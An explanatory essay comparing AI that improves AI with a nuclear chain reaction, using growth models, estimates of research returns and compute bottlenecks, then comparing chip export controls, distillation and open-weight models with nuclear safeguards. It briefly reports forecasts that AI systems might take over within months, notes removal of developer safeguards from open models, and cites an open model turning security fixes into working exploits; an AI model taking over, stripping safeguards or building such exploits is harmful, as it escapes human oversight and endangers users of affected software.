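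Goldie expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and argues that chips must therefore make better use of existing factories and data centres. Better designs get more work out of each silicon wafer. But a 10,000-fold gain from design alone would take about 13 doublings, or one every four and a half months, and OpenAI waited longer than that for its first chip samples.

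AI most resembles a weapons programme in this dependence on factories and equipment. A state with an excellent centrifuge design still has to build thousands of centrifuges and run them for months, and a company with an excellent chip design still has to wait for a factory to make the chips. The comparison is weaker for chips already in use, because better software can improve their performance without new manufacturing. On parts of one model, software that OpenAI's AI wrote for Jalapeño ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions OpenAI's engineers had written.

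## Does AI that improves AI behave like a nuclear chain reaction?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of a Berkeley institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked what would have to be true for Good to be right. Someone who uses intelligence to build better intelligence can use the gain to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared this process with the first nuclear reactor and asked whether it would die out or grow explosively.

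### Fermi's pile

Enrico Fermi's team built that reactor in 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so more of them split uranium atoms. A pile's multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another.

When k is below 1, every chain of splitting atoms dies out, but new chains keep starting because a few uranium atoms split by themselves. Each chain splits 1/(1 − k) atoms on average, which is ten at k = 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and a thousand at 0.999. Each new layer makes the pile more active, but the activity levels off as long as k stays below 1.

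When k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing instead of leveling off. At k = 1.001, a thousand splitting atoms lead to 1,001 in the next round, and the number doubles about every 700 rounds until someone stops the reaction or the pile damages itself. Raising k from 0.999 to 1.001, an increase of only a fifth of a percent, takes the pile from a steady level of activity to runaway growth.

Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass k = 1 at the 57th layer. On 2 December 1942, with that layer in place, his team withdrew the last neutron-absorbing control rod. k rose to about 1.0006, and activity doubled roughly every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a little under one percent of the neutrons come out seconds or even a minute late, and with k so close to 1 the reaction could not grow without them. If all the neutrons had come out at once, activity would have doubled in about a second.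 The delay therefore largely determined how fast the reaction grew once k passed 1.

Yudkowsky worries that AI might have a similar threshold. AI systems could speed up AI research modestly for years, with each gain leading to a smaller one, until a small improvement made each gain lead to a larger one.

### A growth model

Economists can make the comparison more exact with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. For the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, a common version is:

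dA/dt = c(AC)^λ A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- C is compute, which stays fixed, and c is a constant.
- AC is the research effort. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
- λ measures how much additional effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
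- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is cC^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises and progress accelerates, while if λ is smaller, progress slows down. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

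Suppose λ = 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the second doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the first, or about eight months. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes only 1.64 times as much research, so the second takes 0.82 times as long, or about five months.

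| Time taken, in months | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 8.1 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Fifth doubling | 19.7 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Tenth doubling | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 321 | 60 | 29 |

At r = 1.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 33 months. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so something the formula leaves out must slow or stop the doublings before then.

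### Why r is not k

A reactor with k above 1 grows exponentially, because k stays the same from one round to the next and activity doubles at regular intervals. AI improves this way only when r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. A reactor with k below 1 settles at a steady level, whereas AI with r = 0.7 keeps improving, and after 27 years its algorithms are a thousand times as efficient.

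The threshold is also much harder to detect in AI than in a nuclear pile. A pile at k = 1.0006 becomes millions of times more active within an hour, while one at 0.9994 stays flat. AI progress looks almost the same over the first thousandfold gain whether r is 1.02 or 0.98, because the tenth doubling takes 5.3 months at 1.02 and 6.8 months at 0.98.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines something closer to k. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, divides the strength of the feedback from AI into AI research by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result the "recursive reproduction number". When it is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in later systems, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. This number is r in the formula above. It is like k because Burtsev uses it to follow the effect of one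 extra improvement, as physicists use k to follow one extra neutron.

The value of r also affects whether a leading company pulls away from its rivals. Suppose two companies have the same chips and follow the same growth formula, but one is six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as efficient as the laggard. After its tenth doubling, the leader is still twice as efficient if r = 1, but only about 4 percent more efficient if r = 0.7, and about 18 times as efficient if r = 1.4. The runaway lead that Raskin fears therefore requires both r above 1 and a laggard that can't copy the leader's work.

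Burtsev also includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on research, which corresponds to Fermi's late neutrons. Training a new system takes time, and Burtsev's simulations assume six months. With a reproduction number of 1.4, an extra gain then takes at least a year to double, however much research the company does, so growth no longer leaps to infinity.

Improvements also pass between companies, through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and each adds 0.3 to the other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.1. The Hiroshima bomb used the same principle, firing one piece of uranium into another when neither was enough for a runaway reaction alone. So a regulator who checked each company separately could miss a chain reaction running through the whole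 industry.

The reproduction number need not stay above 1. In Burtsev's simulations, it rises as AI takes over more research and falls again as the ideas within a given approach run out. Without feedback, the simulated step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years. Feedback too weak ever to bring the number to 1 still shortens this to 53 years. Feedback that briefly pushes the number above 1 shortens it to 12 years, and the strongest feedback Burtsev tried shortens it to less than six months. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to illustrate a range of outcomes, so the figures are not forecasts.

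### How large is r?

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how fast research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns (r above 1 in this model) even if nobody made any more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to one study they use, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. They take it that the number of staff and the compute used for experiments also triple each year. The two growth rates are equal, so their estimate of r is 1, which is the threshold.

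Other studies give very different rates of improvement. One found that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, and another found tenfold growth a year when it counted the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 at these rates, respectively.

The figures for research effort are also weak. Estimates of staff growth count employees who aren't researchers, and AI companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI that writes code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than staff numbers, r is lower than estimates based on those numbers. The estimates of r also come mostly from years when people did the research, and AI systems doing research might run out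 of good ideas sooner, or find some that people missed.

AI still does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r = 1, sustaining an acceleration requires those 4.5 points to double the research effort too, or roughly 15 percent more effort for each point.

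They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower.

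But the 9 percent is an average, and newer models seem to help more with each point. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists, call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and write that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Current data can't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace doesn't settle this either. The pace can double once, when people hand part of the work to AI, and then stay at the new level. Burtsev stresses that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A pace that kept rising while the number of people and chips stayed the same would be better evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the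 later speed-up look larger than it was.

As the pile grew, Fermi could measure its neutrons and predict the layer at which it would become critical. Anthropic has the closest equivalent data on AI but has kept most of it secret. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that revealing what drives the speed-up in its AI development "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

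### Three loops

The discussion so far applies to a fixed number and quality of chips, but AI can affect both. Analysts therefore distinguish a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which run on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs chips that do more work. The design stage of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was very fast, but it will still take nearly three years from the start of design to deliver most of the chips. In the chip production loop, AI helps to make more chips, either by running factories better or by earning the money to build new ones, which take years to build.

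Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. If r were 0.7 for software, and the loops that run through chips and money added 0.4, progress would accelerate even though neither part would be enough alone. AI companies already have a version of the money loop, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Investors still provide most of the funds, however.

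The loops that depend on hardware are slower and easier for outsiders to interrupt. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A software loop with r above 1 could start and finish inside a few companies before anyone built another factory.

Software improvements also have limits. A kernel that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can get at most twice as fast. If AI speeds up only one part of training, the rest takes up a growing share of the total time and limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law implies. Cunningham and colleagues think this will probably produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever is holding it back. They also think acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across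 the whole economy.

### The shortage of experiments

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. In 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait for chips.

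How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two start out equally important, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while the number of experiments stays the same. If careful thought can replace experiments fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2, in economists' terms), research effort might rise 30-fold, and r could stay above 1. If replacing them is hard (an elasticity of 0.5), effort less than doubles, however many researchers are added, and the feedback soon dies away.

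*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The answer depends on the model used. In the basic model, researchers and compute can replace each other. In a second model, which assumes that experiments need more compute as the leading AI systems grow, each is of little use without the other. Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine economists who wrote the 2026 paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

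Eth and Davidson think AI companies could get around the shortage, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. This helps only if small experiments teach researchers enough. If they have to try each idea on a model as powerful as the latest one, the experiments grow as fast as the algorithms become more efficient.

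Gundlach and colleagues, whose study Cunningham's group discusses, found that algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only with more compute to train on, so progress with a fixed number of chips would stop. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

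METR found that Anthropic faced no serious bottleneck, but the finding covers only the next twelve months, and METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding is also not a direct test of the objection, because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report in November, and Patel had been moving in that direction too. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which he expects within a couple of years, was "possibly only a couple of months away" (quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced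 so fast in mathematics, although ideas are easier to check there than in AI research.

On Patel's podcast that month, Christiano said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months at the current pace, and called for a pause. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports this and warns that some people are overreacting. Thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, a lower estimate than that of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

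Erdil gives a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is among the most cautious forecasts from people who take the possibility seriously. He has helped estimate the returns to research, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His timeline has shortened too. On Patel's podcast in 2025, he expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades.

These forecasters differ in what they are predicting. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 has predicted when the formula with AC in it will begin to apply, but not the value of r. With r at 0.7, full automation would bring a large jump in the pace of research followed by a slowdown. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, Good did not distinguish automation from acceleration, because he assumed that a machine able to improve itself would keep doing so at an increasing rate.

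Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate what would follow automation by combining the initial jump, r and the distance to the limits of software. They guess that there is about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Since r is one of the inputs, these odds are no more reliable than the estimates of r.

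In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates a 25 percent chance that AI could do 90 percent of knowledge work by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He calls self-improvement one of the largest gaps in his understanding, because nobody has seen what happens when there is far more AI talent than compute. He writes that progress could fizzle out for lack of chips or "go vertical".

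## Can AI be kept from spreading as fissile material has been?

Better algorithms let a company get more out of the chips it already owns, and AI now helps to find such algorithms. This complicates any plan to limit the spread of AI by limiting chips. Such plans borrow from the control of uranium and plutonium, which has worked fairly well, partly because inspectors can count those materials.

### How inspectors keep count

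The IAEA checks a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator declares its stock of nuclear material, records everything that arrives or leaves, and periodically measures what it has. Inspectors compare the result with the records and take their own measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. It should have 600 left, so if the inspectors find 597, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Some may be stuck in the pipes, and no measurement is exact, so the inspectors work out whether honest error could explain the gap.

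They also need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched less than that. These figures allow for waste in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has said that four can be enough.

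The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium still in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors have to catch a theft before the bomb is ready, so they check the metal most often.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Without them, an operator could replace real fuel rods with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. They matter most at large plants, where a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a lot of material. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error.

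None of this detects an undeclared plant. Inspectors learned in the 1990s that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA then began to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole, and it wrote the Additional Protocol to get wider access. According to its glossary, the IAEA can still provide only "credible assurances", and absolute assurance is impossible.

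### Most states did not want the bomb

Safeguards were much weaker when most governments decided whether to build nuclear weapons. In Asterisk, Robichaud compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. Several states with weapons programmes had not joined, and members could build up their nuclear industries without breaking any rule.

Forecasters expected the bomb to spread because they assumed any state able to build it would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. About a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, including Sweden, Canada and Australia. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more states with the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads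 in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

Robichaud thinks a norm against having the bomb may have been the most important influence, in addition to security guarantees and the threat of punishment. Regional treaties strengthened this norm. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Governments had less reason to build a bomb out of fear of their neighbours once those neighbours had signed too.

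The norm did much less to restrain states that already had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

This history is discouraging for anyone who wants to control AI only by controlling its ingredients. Export controls and inspections had to stop only a few determined states, because most others had lost interest in nuclear weapons. Nearly every government and large company wants AI. Robichaud hopes for a narrower norm against powerful systems that improve themselves, which would permit ordinary AI as the nuclear norm permitted power stations. But the United States and China are the closest to building such systems, and their position is more like that of the two superpowers, which kept building nuclear weapons, than that of Sweden, which gave up its weapons program.

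### Counting chips from space

Some researchers think governments could still control chips as they control uranium. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, officials can count them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is also hopeful that inspectors could check compliance with limits on AI chips if governments prepare well in advance.

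A recent estimate of a Chinese data centre supports them on counting. Huawei runs one of China's largest AI sites at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI worked out its size without going there. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how:

1. Researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs.
2. From this they calculated how much heat the site could get rid of, and so how much electricity its computers could use.
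3. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between selling a chip and installing it.

The site's cooling equipment could handle 286 megawatts, counting a building not yet in use. Its electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts, so the two estimates roughly agree.

Epoch AI concluded in *Huawei Horinger* that the Horinger site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. It estimates that together they can do as many calculations per second as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a common unit. It also estimates that the site draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion.

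This is only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 is larger because it draws about 5.6 times as much power and its chips, Nvidia's latest, do about 2.5 times as much work per watt. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the constraint. Horinger should grow by about 70 percent by early 2028, but the record for the largest site will more than quadruple in the same time if it keeps doubling every seven months.

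Epoch's method works for large sites, and its data-centre survey covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. A few hundred chips in an ordinary office building are harder to find because they give off no radiation and look like any other computers. Inspectors can also stop tracking uranium once a reactor has used it up, but they would have to keep tracking chips, which can start training a new model the same day they finish another.

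### Can anyone be shut out?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning a necessary ingredient that its holders can keep from others. They call the nuclear control system essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members hold something that nobody can get without them. Chips come closest for AI, but smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies can learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls gain governments limited time, and that governments should think harder about how to use it.

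AI chips are easier to smuggle than fissile material, even though they are far bulkier. Eight kilograms of plutonium would fill less than half a litre, while the chips for a large training run, in their servers, weigh hundreds of tonnes. But plutonium is guarded from the moment it is produced, and hardly anyone has a lawful reason to buy it. Companies all over the world buy AI chips, so a smuggler needs only a plausible front company and a false delivery address.

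Making substitutes has proved much harder than Horowitz and Kahn's argument might suggest. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing from each gigabyte in 2026, and will get nine times as much in 2028. Together, these advantages mean Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

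Access to chips can therefore be largely restricted, at least for the rest of this decade. But limiting a rival to 1 percent of the American supply would fail with plutonium. The United States has declared about 95 tonnes, and 1 percent of that would be enough for more than a hundred weapons. Nuclear controls succeed only if they keep a state at zero, while chip controls meant to keep China behind can succeed even if it has a substantial AI industry.

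### American rules in late 2026

The United States has not been consistent about that purpose. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, which was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. In January, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports must not reduce the supply for American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

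By the end of May 2026, the department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, out of 3.4 million requested. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have military backing. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the approved chips would have had roughly ten times the capacity of Horinger. A critic of the sales, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029.

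Most of the approved chips seem not to have arrived. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the records marked the orders "not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. If each cost roughly $25,000, which is a guess, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission to import them, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Huang had resigned a week earlier, amid a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's business in China.

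Nuclear suppliers seldom had customers whose own governments refused the goods. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, which is the incentive to find substitutes that Horowitz and Kahn describe. Beijing also kept favouring Chinese chips when it could have had American ones, which weakens Huang's argument that selling chips to China would keep it on American technology. Huang could answer that Beijing had already learned from the earlier controls not to rely on an American supplier.

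Chinese companies also got access to advanced chips by renting them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there did the computing for Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies that could not buy the chips believed they could lawfully pay for time on them. A company that trains a model in Malaysia can send the weights home over the internet, whereas a state that enriches uranium in another country has to bring the product home past border guards.

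In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them out this way. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, much as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had called for such checks, arguing that Washington could not otherwise know how China was getting around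 its rules.

### A threshold that moves

A limit of 750 chips looks low, since leading companies train on tens of thousands. Whether it stays low depends on algorithmic efficiency.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, but might average 4 × 10^14 in a real training run. At that rate, 29,000 chips would take a hundred days to do a run of 10^26 operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the middle estimate Cunningham and colleagues used in 2026, reaching the same capability would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. After two years, 3,200 chips could do the training in a hundred days.

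The other estimates they discuss give quite different results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Time until the run takes only 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 | 13,000 | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4,600 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 290 | 1 year |

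At the new American limit, 750 H100s running for a year would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. With two more years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, that would be enough to train a model that takes almost 10^26 operations today. The regulator could lower the limit by two thirds every year to offset these gains, but it would soon be checking small universities and hospitals.

The equivalent change for the bomb has been small. If four kilograms of plutonium can now do what took six in 1945, designers have cut the requirement by a third in eighty years. The IAEA can therefore use the same significant quantity for decades, and a state that falls short of it today won't have enough next year just because someone published a better design.

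AI used as a design tool makes this worse for regulators. It can find better training methods and reduce the disadvantage of inferior chips. Part of Nvidia's advantage is software that engineers have tuned for years, and AI can now do some of that tuning for other chips, as it did for OpenAI's Jalapeño. The position can change quickly. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, still ran its models mostly on Western chips, and that using Huawei's had delayed the training of its next one. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one on them, so this does not mean that DeepSeek can do without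 Nvidia.

### What a lead in chips is worth

Supporters of chip controls can reasonably reply that efficiency also helps whoever has the most compute. If a new method triples what every chip can do, a company with fourteen times as many chips as its rival still has fourteen times the effective computing power. It can use the method to train a far more capable model. It will also have more copies of AI models doing research, because each running copy needs chips. On this view, AI that improves AI makes it more important to control chips.

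How much time a lead in chips buys can be estimated with a short formula. Call the leader's compute divided by the follower's R, and the yearly growth in effective compute g, which counts both additional chips and better algorithms. Then

lag in years = ln R / ln g

The compute behind top models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and efficiency about threefold, so g is about 13.5. A 16-fold lead in compute then amounts to about 13 months, and even a hundredfold lead to only 21 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also calculated that a roughly 16-fold lead in training compute would put the United States about 13 months ahead of China if Chinese companies could not learn from the outputs of American models.

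These figures assume that the follower's chip supply grows as fast as the leader's. If export controls froze that supply, the follower could progress only by improving its algorithms. It would need about two and a half years to close a 16-fold gap with the leader's present level, and the leader would have advanced by then. That is the best case for export controls, and smuggling, renting chips and Huawei's own production all weaken it.

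Faster research would shorten the delay too. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress everywhere, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year. The follower would then close the same deficit in 15 months instead of 30, even with no new chips. If only the leader's progress sped up, the gap would widen.

Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on the danger. In a military rivalry, the aim is to stay ahead, and a lead in chips can keep the leader ahead for as long as the chips stay scarce. But a model that can help a novice make a deadly virus is dangerous no matter how much better other models are, and chip controls can only postpone the day when many people can train one. The leader may use the time to prepare, by speeding up vaccine production or repairing software, but it can't keep the ability to itself permanently.

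### Copies and imitations

Chip controls do even less about models that someone else has already trained. Nuclear safeguards centre on accounting, in which inspectors compare a site's stock with its records. That comparison would reveal the theft of three kilograms of plutonium, but not the copying of a company's model weights, because the company keeps the originals. Seals and cameras could still help to catch the thief.

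Developers publish open-weight models to win customers and attract outside engineers, so nobody has to steal them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. That gap is eight points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because developers can tune a model for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Both gaps are much shorter than the decades most states would have needed to build a bomb, if they had wanted one.

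A company without the best chips can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The company sends the rival's model many questions, collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Its model learns from worked solutions that the rival may have used enormous amounts of compute to obtain, and the company needs far fewer chips and no access to the rival's weights. The rival can limit heavy users, close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, but it can't sell access to the model without giving customers the answers. Buying electricity from a nuclear power station, by contrast, doesn't help customers learn to build a reactor.

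Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months, leaving an American lead of about six and a half months. The estimate is rough because it relies on a model of what would have happened without distillation. American accusations against particular companies are also disputed. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, is accused of using distillation and training partly on restricted chips in Thailand. China's embassy has called the claims unfounded.

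Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber abilities, close to the four to seven months that a British government institute reported in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch also tested GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

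Anthropic was relying on this kind of head start when it gave its Mythos model to a small group of companies so that they could repair their systems first. If open models are also half a year behind Mythos, the companies had about six months before anyone could download the weights of a comparable open model and remove the developer's safeguards.

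## How have governments controlled tools that help to make weapons?

Governments also try to control the machines that enrich uranium and shape bomb parts, mainly by requiring export licences. An AI system that designs algorithms or chips is more like these machines than like plutonium, because the machines are used to make other things and many have ordinary industrial buyers.

### The nuclear suppliers' two lists

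In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common rules. The group now has 48 member governments and keeps two lists of items whose export they control.

The first list covers items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* describes as "especially designed or prepared for nuclear use", including reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and their software. It is called the trigger list because selling one of these items triggers IAEA safeguards.

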